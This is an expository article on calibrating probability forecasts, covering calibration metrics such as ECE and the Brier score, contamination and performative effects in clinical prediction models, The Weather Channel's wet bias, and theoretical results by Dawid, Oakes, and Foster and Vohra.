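# Calibration of Uncertainty Estimates in Deployed Predictive Systems

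## What calibration means and which cases count

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a predictive system states and how often the predicted events occur. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that value. If it rains on only 50 of them, the service is overconfident. The idea has long been used in meteorology, and forecasters still use the score for probability forecasts that Glenn Brier published in 1950. It also applies to image classifiers, hospital risk scores for patients, and language models that people ask about an election. Most users cannot inspect how these systems produce their probabilities, but anyone who keeps a record can compare them with what happened.

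Comparing predictions with outcomes is often difficult because the predictor was exposed to the outcomes, its predictions affect them, or it changes over time. The answer to a question may have been in a language model's training data. A doctor may treat a patient whom a model has flagged and so prevent the predicted event. Developers also correct and retrain their predictors, sometimes on the predictors' own answers, so a record from before a change is weak evidence about the system after it.

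### The definition

For a yes-or-no event, write Y = 1 if the event occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p.

Forecasts are calibrated if, among the cases with forecast p, the event occurs in a share p. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) reviews many competing notions of calibration and shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, many of them are equivalent to this condition. With more than two possible outcomes, these notions are no longer equivalent.

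One small record will serve for most of what follows. A forecaster issues 100 forecasts, using only two values.

| Forecast | Cases | Events that occurred | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Events she rated unlikely happened somewhat more often than she predicted, and events she rated likely happened less often. Her probabilities were overconfident, meaning they were too extreme at both ends.

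A classifier is a system that assigns an input to one of several classes (this photograph shows a cat, a dog or a fox). It produces a probability for each class, and people usually look only at the class with the highest one. The probability of that top answer is the classifier's confidence, and the matching condition is

P(top answer is right | confidence = c) = c.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates the condition with ten inputs whose top answers all have confidence 0.7. The condition holds at that value if seven of the answers are right, but not if only four are. A forecast can meet the condition and still give the wrong probabilities for every class except its top answer. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast that gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, when the classes occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top answer has confidence 0.4 and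 is right 40% of the time, so the condition holds, even though the second class is the most likely.

The 100 forecasts can also be read this way. A forecast of 0.2 is the answer "no" with confidence 0.8, so all 100 top answers have confidence 0.8. Of these, 30 + 42 = 72 are right, so accuracy is 0.72 and confidence exceeds it by 0.08.

A stricter condition asks for calibration within groups. For every group G in some chosen collection,

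P(Y = 1 | forecast = p, case in G) = p.

Multicalibration, which Perdomo (2025) defines in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, requires forecasts to be calibrated within groups as well as overall. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to 60 cases, 30 from the coast and 30 from inland. The event occurs in 27 of the coastal cases and 15 of the inland ones. If she corrects her forecast to 0.7, it matches the frequency across all 60 cases but is too low for the coast, where the frequency is 0.9, and too high for inland, where it is 0.5.

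### Drawing and scoring the record

To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts the forecasts into bins, often of equal width. *Socrates Loss* (2026) uses M bins of width 1/M, as is usual for classifiers. For each bin, one plots the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that occurred on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated predictor produces points on the diagonal. The 100 forecasts give two points, (0.2, 0.25) and (0.8, 0.70). The first is above the diagonal because those forecasts were too low, and the second is below it because those forecasts were too high.

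*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds error bars to its example diagram of 500 simulated cases in ten bins, and they are useful here too. The standard errors are roughly 0.07 for the left point and 0.06 for the right. The gap of 0.05 is within one standard error and the gap of 0.10 is within two, so a hundred forecasts do not settle whether this forecaster is miscalibrated. The arithmetic below still takes her observed frequencies at face value.

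The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in b − average forecast in b|.

This gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that the result depends on the bins, which can hide opposite errors. This is one of several statistical faults that have mattered most for image classifiers.

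The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With a forecast of 0.2, an event that occurs adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the total, and one that doesn't occur adds 0.2² = 0.04. With a forecast of 0.8, these two values are swapped. The 40 forecasts of 0.2 add 10 × 0.64 + 30 × 0.04 = 7.6, and the 60 forecasts of 0.8 add 42 × 0.04 + 18 × 0.64 = 13.2. The total is 20.8 over 100 cases, so the Brier score is 0.208.

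That number mixes several things, and a standard decomposition separates them. Overall, 52 of the 100 events occurred, a base rate of 0.52.

- Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between forecast and frequency: 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.007. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
- Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distances between each bin's frequency and the base rate: 0.4 × 0.27² + 0.6 × 0.18² = 0.0486. Higher is better, since it means that the forecaster found groups of cases that really do differ.
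- Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. It depends on the events alone.

Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.007 − 0.0486 + 0.2496 = 0.208, the Brier score again.

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose another forecaster says 0.52 every time. Events occur in 52% of her cases, so her ECE is 0. Her reliability and resolution terms are also 0, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.2496. She is perfectly calibrated on this record but scores worse than the overconfident forecaster. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives an extreme example of this contrast. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who says only 0 or 1 and is never wrong.

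Decisions show how useful each property is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses the example of a person who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. In a version with slightly different losses, carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 1 and getting wet without it means a loss of 2, so carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds one third. Someone who follows the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 leaves the umbrella at home on 40 days and carries it on 60. She expects to lose 40 × 0.2 × 2 + 60 × 0.2 × 1 = 28, but actually loses 10 × 2 + 18 × 1 = 38. Someone who follows the constant forecast of 0.52 carries the umbrella every day, expects to lose 48, and loses 48. The constant forecast is calibrated and predicted the loss correctly, but following it led to a larger loss than following the other forecasts.

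If the first forecaster had said 0.25 and 0.70 instead, her follower would have made the same choices and suffered the same loss of 38, but would have expected that loss. Höltgen cites a 2025 paper by Perdomo and Recht, who argue that calibration helps communication by giving people a shared reading of the numbers, but otherwise "doesn't mean much". Höltgen replies that, of two predictors that distinguish cases equally well, the calibrated one guarantees better decisions. For this umbrella carrier, the correction changes no decision, because 0.7 and 0.8 are both above one third. It does matter to someone with a threshold of 0.75, who acts on a forecast of 0.8 but would do better not to act. Höltgen's reply therefore seems right for a predictor that serves many people with different thresholds, and less compelling for one with a single user and threshold.

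Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event occurred has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. The record contains 52 × 48 = 2,496 such pairs. The case with the event has the higher forecast in 1,260 pairs and the lower in 180, and the two tie in 1,056. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.716. Every pair ties for the constant forecaster, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a change that preserves the order can repair or ruin calibration without changing the AUROC. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to every event that will occur and 0.4 to every event that will not has an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.4.

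| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 and 0.8, as issued | 0.08 | 0.208 | 0.716 |
| Always 0.52 | 0 | 0.2496 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 0.70, corrected afterwards | 0 | 0.201 | 0.716 |

The Brier score is responsive to both properties, and it is also a proper scoring rule. That means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports her actual probability, provided the report does not affect the outcome. A short calculation shows why. Say that she gives the event probability q and reports p. She expects a score of (1 − p)² with probability q and of p² with probability 1 − q, and

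q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only if p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while hedging to 0.5 gives 0.25 and exaggerating to 1.0 gives 0.30. But if the score is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the honest 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated 1.0 has 0.30, so she does best by reporting more confidence than she has. ECE is not proper either, since a forecaster who can tell the two kinds of case apart gets no worse a score by reporting the base rate for both.

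The calculation treats q as fixed. If announcing p changes q, the second term also changes, and an honest forecast may no longer minimise the sum.

### Whose frequency

A single event either occurs or does not, so it has no frequency. Höltgen discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that her risk of breast cancer was 87%. That number was presumably the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients by other characteristics could have given her a different number.

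Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics examination. We could take as his risk of failing the rate at which he fails other examinations, or the rate at which other students fail this one. Both choices are defensible, and the two rates usually differ. This is the reference class problem, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Matching people on more characteristics does not obviously help, because the group shrinks until it contains only the original person. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points to well-documented cases in which valid methods assign very different risks to the same patient, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

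Dawid then starts from individual probabilities instead of deriving them from a group. The forecaster may state any probabilities she likes, and Dawid tests them against frequencies in sets of cases. The result can depend on the choice of set. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, the constant forecaster's 50% matches the frequency over the whole year but not over the odd days alone. The most demanding test allows any set that one can pick out with the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid shows that if two forecasters with the same information both pass this test, their probabilities must converge in the long run. But a forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of people and still pass, so the test cannot determine any one person's risk.

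Calibration is therefore a property of a predictor on a particular set of cases. In the example above, the forecast of 0.7 is calibrated on all sixty cases together, but not on the thirty coastal cases or the thirty inland cases taken separately. Calibration also does not require the world to be random. Dawid notes that someone who believes everything happens by necessity can still ask for forecasts that are calibrated relative to what the forecaster knew.

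### When a measured frequency carries over

People measure calibration because they want to rely on the next forecast, which concerns a case outside the record. Höltgen gives a formal reason to think that the past can be a guide. If d cases are drawn at random from a population, the average error in the sample (forecast minus outcome) will usually be close to the average error in the population. The share of possible samples whose average error exceeds the population's by ε or more is less than exp(−dε²/2), and the same bound holds for samples that fall short by ε or more. If the population's average error is 0.2, for example, at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of the samples of 500. A good result on a large random sample is therefore hard to get by luck. For samples of 100 cases the bound is nearly useless, since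 it allows up to 61% of them to exceed the population's average error by 0.1 or more, though the true share is smaller.

All of this assumes that the sample comes from the population on which the predictor will be used. Medical statisticians have pressed this point hardest. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, use the example of T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. It was built and tested in Manchester hospitals, and a London hospital can learn little from that test, because patients and baseline risk differ between places, and the relation between the measurements and the disease may also differ. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the tested and the intended population a validation gap, and observe that a gap in time always remains, because use comes after testing. *There is no such thing as a validated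 prediction model* (2023) draws the stronger conclusion stated in its title.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) reports that when a model does poorly in new data, the loss is more likely to be in calibration than in discrimination. This might happen if a disease becomes rarer for everyone, since the model can still rank patients correctly while its risk estimates are all too high.

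### Contaminated cases

A scored case is contaminated if its score misstates performance in the intended use because the answer reached the predictor, the prediction altered the outcome, or a response to the risk altered the outcome.

A test on past events is fair as long as the outcomes are unavailable to the predictor, which is all Höltgen's definition of a prediction requires. A language model tested on last year's elections may fail this condition because the results were in its training data or because it can find them with a search engine.

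For example, suppose the forecaster had already seen the outcomes of 20 of the 60 events forecast at 0.8, and all 20 occurred. Of the other 40 events forecast at 0.8, only 22 occurred, a frequency of 0.55. Excluding the 20 already-seen cases raises the ECE from 0.08 to 0.15. The Brier score on the remaining 80 cases is 0.25, worse than the 0.24 from always forecasting their base rate of 0.4, even though the full record seemed to show an overconfident forecaster with some skill.

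**The inputs record that someone had already recognised the outcome.** A hospital model might estimate the risk of infection using antibiotic orders among its inputs. A doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the estimate rises, and the laboratory confirms the infection a day later. The model appears to have predicted the infection a day early, but its estimate reached the ward after the doctor had already recognised it. This too is leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the predictor through training data, inputs or search results. It is harder to spot than a leaked answer because every input is dated before the outcome.

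**The prediction, or action taken on it, changed the outcome.** A weather forecast does not affect whether it rains. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with intensive care, where a model may warn that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop and staff then prevent the drop by giving fluids and a steroid. An evaluator who only compares the warning with the outcome would count a false alarm. A prediction that influences its own outcome is usually called a performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020).

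The size of the distortion depends on how much more often patients with an alert receive an intervention and how often the intervention prevents the harm, two quantities that *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) separates. Suppose that the 60 forecasts of 0.8 concerned patients, and that 48 of them would have fallen ill without extra treatment, as forecast. Staff treat an additional 15 of the 60, chosen without regard to who would fall ill, and the treatment works half the time. On average, this spares 6 patients and 42 fall ill, as in the original table. We therefore cannot tell from the counts alone whether the forecaster was overconfident and its warnings were ignored, or was perfectly calibrated and its warnings prevented some of the illness.

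Predictions can also make the predicted outcome more likely, for instance when doctors withhold treatment from a patient whose predicted chance of survival is low. The model's record then looks better than it should. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses models whose use harms patients even though their measured performance does not degrade after deployment.

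The reason to check calibration on clean cases follows from the condition for carrying over. People rely on an election forecast before anyone knows the result, so cases in which the predictor already knew it differ from the cases in which people use the forecast. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know what will happen without treatment, and patients who were treated because of the forecast do not show how often the outcome occurs in untreated patients. But keeping only clean cases can create a validation gap. If staff treat the sickest patients first, an evaluator who drops everyone they treated to avoid contamination is left with the healthier ones. Sometimes it is better to keep the treated patients and estimate what would have happened without treatment, though this requires assumptions about how well the treatment works.

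Perdomo, by contrast, holds that a predictor whose predictions affect events should be judged by its expected loss over the outcomes it helps produce. On that view, the right data are the 42 patients who fell ill, rather than the 48 who would have fallen ill if nobody had used the forecast.

### Predictors that change

In the last row of the earlier table, the forecaster replaced 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.25 and 0.70. This is a mild case of self-modification, which here means any change to a predictor driven by its own outputs or record. Recalibration corrects stated probabilities after training so that they match observed frequencies. The simplest version divides the model's raw scores by a single adjustable number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme. Applying a temperature of about 1.47 to the log-odds of the 100 forecasts turns 0.2 into 0.28 and 0.8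 into 0.72, which lowers the ECE on the record from 0.08 to 0.024. The ECE cannot reach zero because the forecaster erred by different amounts at 0.2 and 0.8, and the same temperature has to be used for both.

Larger changes go by the same name. A hospital may refit its model to the outcomes of patients who arrived after the model went into use. A developer may train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, or on text the model wrote itself. These changes alter the predictor to very different degrees, but after any of them, the old record describes a system that no longer exists, and the cases used to make the change cannot also be used to test it. The corrected forecaster has an ECE of 0 in the table because she took her new numbers from the same cases on which she is scored.

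Contamination makes this worse, because a predictor that learns from its record also learns from whatever distorted that record. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that recalibration becomes difficult once treatment has changed the relation between the predictors and the outcome. Of the sixty patients in the earlier example, 48 would have fallen ill without the extra treatment, so the original forecast of 0.80 was correct for untreated patients. A hospital that sees 42 illnesses and lowers the forecast to 0.70 matches the observed frequency exactly, but a doctor who then reads 0.70 as the risk without the extra treatment will underestimate that risk by 0.10.

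## Rain forecasters and learning from one's own record

Rain forecasts are a nearly clean test of calibration because announcing a 30% chance of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, and the forecaster learns the outcome within days. The records are also long because the US National Weather Service began including probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities. They concluded that forecasters can do this reliably, which in meteorology means that their probabilities are calibrated. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, report that Murphy and Winkler found a skill score of about 31%, averaged over lead times, for a sample of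 National Weather Service rain forecasts. The skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. For the 100 forecasts in the previous section, it is 1 − 0.208/0.2496, or about 17%.

### A documented wet bias

Bickel and Kim recorded 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website between November 2004 and January 2006, for 42 American cities and up to nine days ahead. They counted a day as wet if the nearest suitable gauge recorded at least 0.01 inches of precipitation between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Even with this clear definition, they had to decide which outcomes to count. They collected the forecasts in the late morning, so for same-day forecasts they excluded rain that had fallen before then, because a forecaster could already have known about it.

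The Weather Channel gave a 20% same-day chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions, or about 271 instead of the 986 expected from calibrated forecasts. If the forecasts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.006, and the gap of 0.145 would be about 25 standard errors. They are not independent, because one storm can bring rain to several cities on the same day. But even if all 42 cities always had the same weather, which would divide the effective sample size by 42, the gap would still be almost four standard errors. The average same-day forecast was 0.052 too high, and the 20% forecasts contributed 0.041 of that.

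As with the umbrella, the error matters only to people whose threshold for acting lies between the forecast and the true frequency. A painter who postponed outdoor work at a 10% chance of rain would lose many good days.

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver gives a popular explanation that commercial forecasters exaggerate small chances of rain because the public resents an unexpected soaking more than an unexpected dry day. Bickel and Kim suggest that the exaggeration came from the way forecasts were edited. Forecasters at The Weather Channel did not edit the probability directly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to match. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. This would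 explain why short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated while the low ones were not. Deliberately exaggerating small chances would produce much the same pattern, though, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

The longer-range forecasts had a different fault.

| Lead time | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
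| Same day | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.095 | 35.9% |
| 3 days | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.140 | 16.1% |
| 6 days | 0.231 | 0.212 | 0.158 | 5.4% |
| 8 days | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.188 | −12.0% |
| 9 days | 0.230 | 0.209 | 0.179 | −8.2% |

Skill has to fall with lead time because the weather becomes harder to predict, but forecasters can remain calibrated by staying close to the base rate. The Weather Channel instead gave a 60% chance of rain in about a quarter of its eight-day forecasts and 0% in another fifth. At nine days, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast, so a forecast of 60% was at least 28 points too high. The company's meteorologists rarely edited forecasts beyond six days, so these came almost directly from the computer. The meteorologists therefore seem to have added both skill and the wet bias to the shorter-range forecasts.

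Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the earlier study with almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts were too high by an average of 0.032 in the cool half of the year and 0.006 in the warm half, compared with 0.014 and 0.064 before. The smaller warm-half error is weak evidence that anyone had fixed the problem, because the stations and collection times differed and an average error near zero can hide errors in opposite directions.

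The National Weather Service's forecasts were instead too low. Its day-ahead forecasts were low by 0.017 in the cool season and 0.030 in the warm season, and its three-day forecasts by 0.050 and 0.060. Some of this error may come from how the agency displayed its forecasts. Its summary page never showed a 0% chance and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues read a missing number as 0%, as they thought most users would. If the agency's forecasters privately gave a 10% chance on three days in ten and the page omitted it, the average published forecast would be 0.03 lower than the average private one. The published forecasts could therefore be too low even if the forecasters' private estimates were calibrated.

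Measured calibration also depends on how the event is defined. At these stations it rained in about 22% of the twelve-hour windows but on about 31 or 32% of whole days. A perfectly calibrated forecast for the whole day would look about 0.1 too high to someone who thought it covered only the daytime.

### Correcting a weather model from its past errors

A weather model simulates the atmosphere on a grid that is too coarse for a particular valley or airport, and it makes some of the same mistakes repeatedly. Since 1968 the National Weather Service has corrected for them with a method called model output statistics. Its statisticians pair each of the model's archived forecasts with what a weather station then recorded, and fit an equation that predicts the observation from the forecast. The equation can correct a bias and can produce a probability of rain from a model that simulates only amounts.

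Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and call the set of runs an ensemble. It is tempting to take 16 wet runs out of 20 as an 80% chance of rain, but raw shares like this are usually not calibrated. For temperature, a common correction treats the future value as normally distributed, with

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean), variance = c + d × (ensemble variance),

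and fits the four numbers to past forecasts and observations. Suppose the ensemble for tomorrow morning has a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. Read directly, it puts the chance of frost at about 0.1%. If past errors give a = −1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2, the corrected mean is 2°C, the corrected standard deviation is about 1.7°C, and the chance of frost is 12%. The model had been too warm and its runs had agreed with each other too closely, and both errors made frost look less likely.

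The correction is valid only for the version of the model it was fitted to. Suppose that when 80% of an old model's runs predicted rain, it rained 65% of the time, so the service learned to publish 65%. The modellers then improve the model, and it now rains on 78% of the days when 80% of runs predict rain. Until someone refits the correction, the service will keep publishing 65%, and its public forecasts will be worse than they were before the model improved.

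A good equation needs at least two years of forecasts from a model that has hardly changed, but since the 1990s weather services have upgraded their models more often than that. One solution is to build an archive of forecasts by running the new model on past weather before it goes into use. The Canadian service instead designed equations that could be updated quickly as new forecasts arrived. The American service last updated the equations for the individual runs of its global ensemble in 2009 and withdrew them in 2019.

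Machine-learned weather models get some of this correction during training. Price and colleagues, in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), trained a model called GenCast on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. If an ensemble is calibrated, its spread matches the typical error of its mean, and the observed value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of its members. GenCast did about as well on both tests as the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, or better, and it was more accurate on most measures. In July 2025 the European Centre put its own machine-learned ensemble into operation. It trained this system with a proper scoring rule that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities, so training directly penalises a spread that is too narrow.

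These results tell us less about rain than about temperature and wind. Price and colleagues left rain out of their main comparison because they doubted the quality of the reconstructed rainfall data they had used to train and test the model. A model that is calibrated against a reconstruction can still be miscalibrated against the rain gauge at the airport. It then needs to be corrected using its past errors, as older models do.

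### A forecaster who is certain of her own calibration

All of these corrections come from someone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes and finds a mismatch. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid used the example of a rain forecaster to ask whether someone who reasons perfectly from her own record could do without such corrections.

Dawid's forecaster is a coherent Bayesian. She starts with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and each morning she states the chance of rain given everything that has happened so far. Let p_t be her forecast for day t, and let Y_t be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't. Some of the days are then selected by a rule, which can be any rule that uses only what she knew before the outcome, such as choosing Tuesdays, days after a storm, or days when her forecast is between 69% and 71%. Dawid proved that if the rule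 selects infinitely many days, she must give probability 1 to the average of Y_t − p_t over those days tending to zero.

Because p_t is the forecaster's probability of rain given the past, her expected value of Y_t − p_t is zero every morning, whatever happened before. Her errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and none has a variance above 1/4. The average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 days. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that the average converges to zero. If we select the days on which she says about 70%, she is certain that it will rain on about 70% of them in the long run.

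A coherent forecaster is certain that she will be well calibrated, whatever she believes about the weather. Suppose one forecaster is convinced that each day has an 80% chance of rain, independently of all the others, and it rains on 550 of the first 1,000 days. Under her beliefs that record was extremely improbable but not impossible, and because she treats the days as independent, her forecast for tomorrow is still 80%. She also remains certain that the long-run frequency will match her forecasts. A second forecaster starts out thinking that the daily chance could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. After the same 1,000 days her forecast is (550 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or 55%. Both forecasters are coherent and both were certain of their calibration from the start, but only the second learned from the record, because her initial beliefs allowed for daily chances other than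 80%.

A coherent forecaster like Dawid's would never accept a recalibration from outside. Her forecast is her probability given the whole record, so if the record gave her a reason to replace 80% with 70%, she would already have done so. A statistician who proposes a correction curve is telling her that her initial beliefs were wrong, but she gives that possibility only the probability those beliefs already assigned to it.

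The result depends on the forecaster seeing the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a forecaster who always knows the previous outcomes expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, if the order of the events makes no difference to her, she expects it only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose she thinks the coming season is equally likely to be wet, with rain on 90% of days, or dry, with rain on 10%. If nobody tells her the outcomes, she forecasts 50% every day and knows in advance that she will be miscalibrated, because the frequency will be 90% or 10%. If she sees the outcomes, one wet day raises her forecast to 82% and a second raises it to 89%. Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That seems too strong for The Weather Channel, which had the outcomes within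 a day and still published a 20% chance of rain when the frequency was 5.5%.

### Rain that defeats every fixed rule

David Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. For any rule that turns the past into a forecast, there is a sequence in which it rains on every day with a forecast chance below 50% and stays dry on all other days. Within each of these two groups of days, every forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points.

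On this weather, the learning forecaster from above says 1/2 on the first day, and it stays dry. She then says 1/3 and it rains, 1/2 and it is dry, 2/5 and it rains, and so on. It rains on half of all days and her forecasts approach one half, so she looks perfectly calibrated if we put her forecasts between 40% and 60% in one bin. We see the failure only when we split that bin at exactly 50%.

Oakes's result is consistent with Dawid's because the coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the sequence on which she is miscalibrated. Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but people sometimes do, so a sequence that depends on the forecast can occur in practice.

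### Calibration without knowing anything about weather

The learning forecaster was nearly right, since her only error was to land on one side or the other of 50%. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who picks at random between nearby values can be calibrated on any sequence. This holds even if the weather depends on her method and her past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on today's random draw.

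A simple version of the method, which Foster published a year later, needs only a running tally for each forecast value. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each tally is the number of wet days that have followed that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. The tally for 0 can't be negative, and the tally for 1 can't be positive. If any tally is exactly zero, she uses that forecast. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values with a positive tally at the lower one and a negative tally at the higher one, and she chooses between them at random.

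Say that it has rained 6 times more than implied after forecasts of 0.5, and 3 times less than implied after forecasts of 0.6. She says 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3, weighting each value by the size of the other's account. Measure her total miscalibration by the sum of the squared accounts, which is at least 36 + 9 = 45. The main part of the expected change in this sum is twice the account times today's error, averaged over her draw:

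- if it rains, 2 × [1/3 × 6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × (−3) × 0.4] = 0.4;
- if it stays dry, 2 × [1/3 × 6 × (−0.5) + 2/3 × (−3) × (−0.6)] = 0.4.

The weather has dropped out of the calculation, leaving only the distance between the two values and a term for the square of today's error, which is never more than 1. If she had simply said 0.5 and it had rained, the sum would have gone up by 6.25. Her accounts therefore grow slowly compared with the number of days, and she can bring the long-run calibration error below any limit by using a fine enough set of values.

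This method doesn't use clouds, pressure or season. In a place where it rains on 21% of days regardless of earlier weather, a forecaster using it would soon give a chance of rain close to 20% almost every day. She would be well calibrated, but her skill score would be about zero. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts had a skill score of 36% despite being badly miscalibrated at the low end.

### What calibration through feedback is worth

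In 1985, well before Foster and Vohra's proof, Teddy Seidenfeld objected that calibration obtained through feedback validates nothing. His argument starts from Dawid's theorem that every coherent forecaster is practically sure of her own long-run calibration. If so, the prospect of calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Foster and Vohra make the objection harder to answer, because their forecaster does become calibrated without having any opinion about the weather.

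Seidenfeld also argued that in the short run calibration gives a forecaster an incentive to misreport. Suppose she has said 70% on nine days and it rained on seven of them. On the tenth and last day of the season, she thinks the chance of rain is 10%. If she says 10%, her expected ECE over the ten days is about 0.09. If she says 70% and it stays dry, it will have rained on seven of the ten days, and her ECE will be 0. Allowing for the 10% chance of rain, her expected ECE from saying 70% is 0.01. Her expected Brier loss for that day, however, is 0.09 if she says 10% and 0.45 if she says 70%.

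I don't need to take a record of calibration as proof of expertise to learn something from a record of miscalibration. 

A forecaster can achieve calibration through bookkeeping alone, so if she gets prompt feedback and remains miscalibrated, she has a fault she could correct without learning any meteorology. Bickel and Kim's finding about the 20% forecasts is best read this way. Good calibration in the same test would have been much weaker evidence that The Weather Channel understood the weather.

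One reply to Seidenfeld is to demand calibration on many subsequences as well as overall. As the previous section explained, two forecasters with the same information who pass the most demanding test of this kind must come to agree. But Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003) that a randomised forecaster can also pass even an infinite list of such tests without knowing how the weather works.

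The reply still achieves something, because passing the tests takes information. In the place where it rains on every odd day and no even day, the bookkeeper must keep separate records for odd and even days to pass a test on odd days alone. Within a few days she will forecast 0 on even days and 1 on odd ones, which is perfect. If the test covers only days when the barometer is falling, she needs a barometer. The more relevant the groups, the closer bookkeeping comes to ordinary learning from data. But this takes time, since with ten forecast values, a thousand separate groups and a hundred cases for each combination, she would need a million forecasts.

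Another reply is to require resolution as well, the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting days into groups that differ in how often it rains. Where it rains at random on 21% of days, the simple bookkeeper has almost no resolution, but neither does anyone else, so no fixed amount can be the standard. Forecasters have to be compared with others on the same days, as a skill score does. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein give this a theoretical basis in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008). They show that although an ignorant forecaster can pass a test taken alone, a simple comparison of two forecasters can identify the one who knows the true probabilities, unless their forecasts are nearly the same.

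In *"Calibeating"* (2023), Foster and Sergiu Hart consider someone who replaces each of another forecaster's numbers with the frequency of rain so far on the days when that forecaster gave that number. On any sequence of outcomes, this removes the original forecaster's calibration error from her Brier score in the long run and preserves her resolution.

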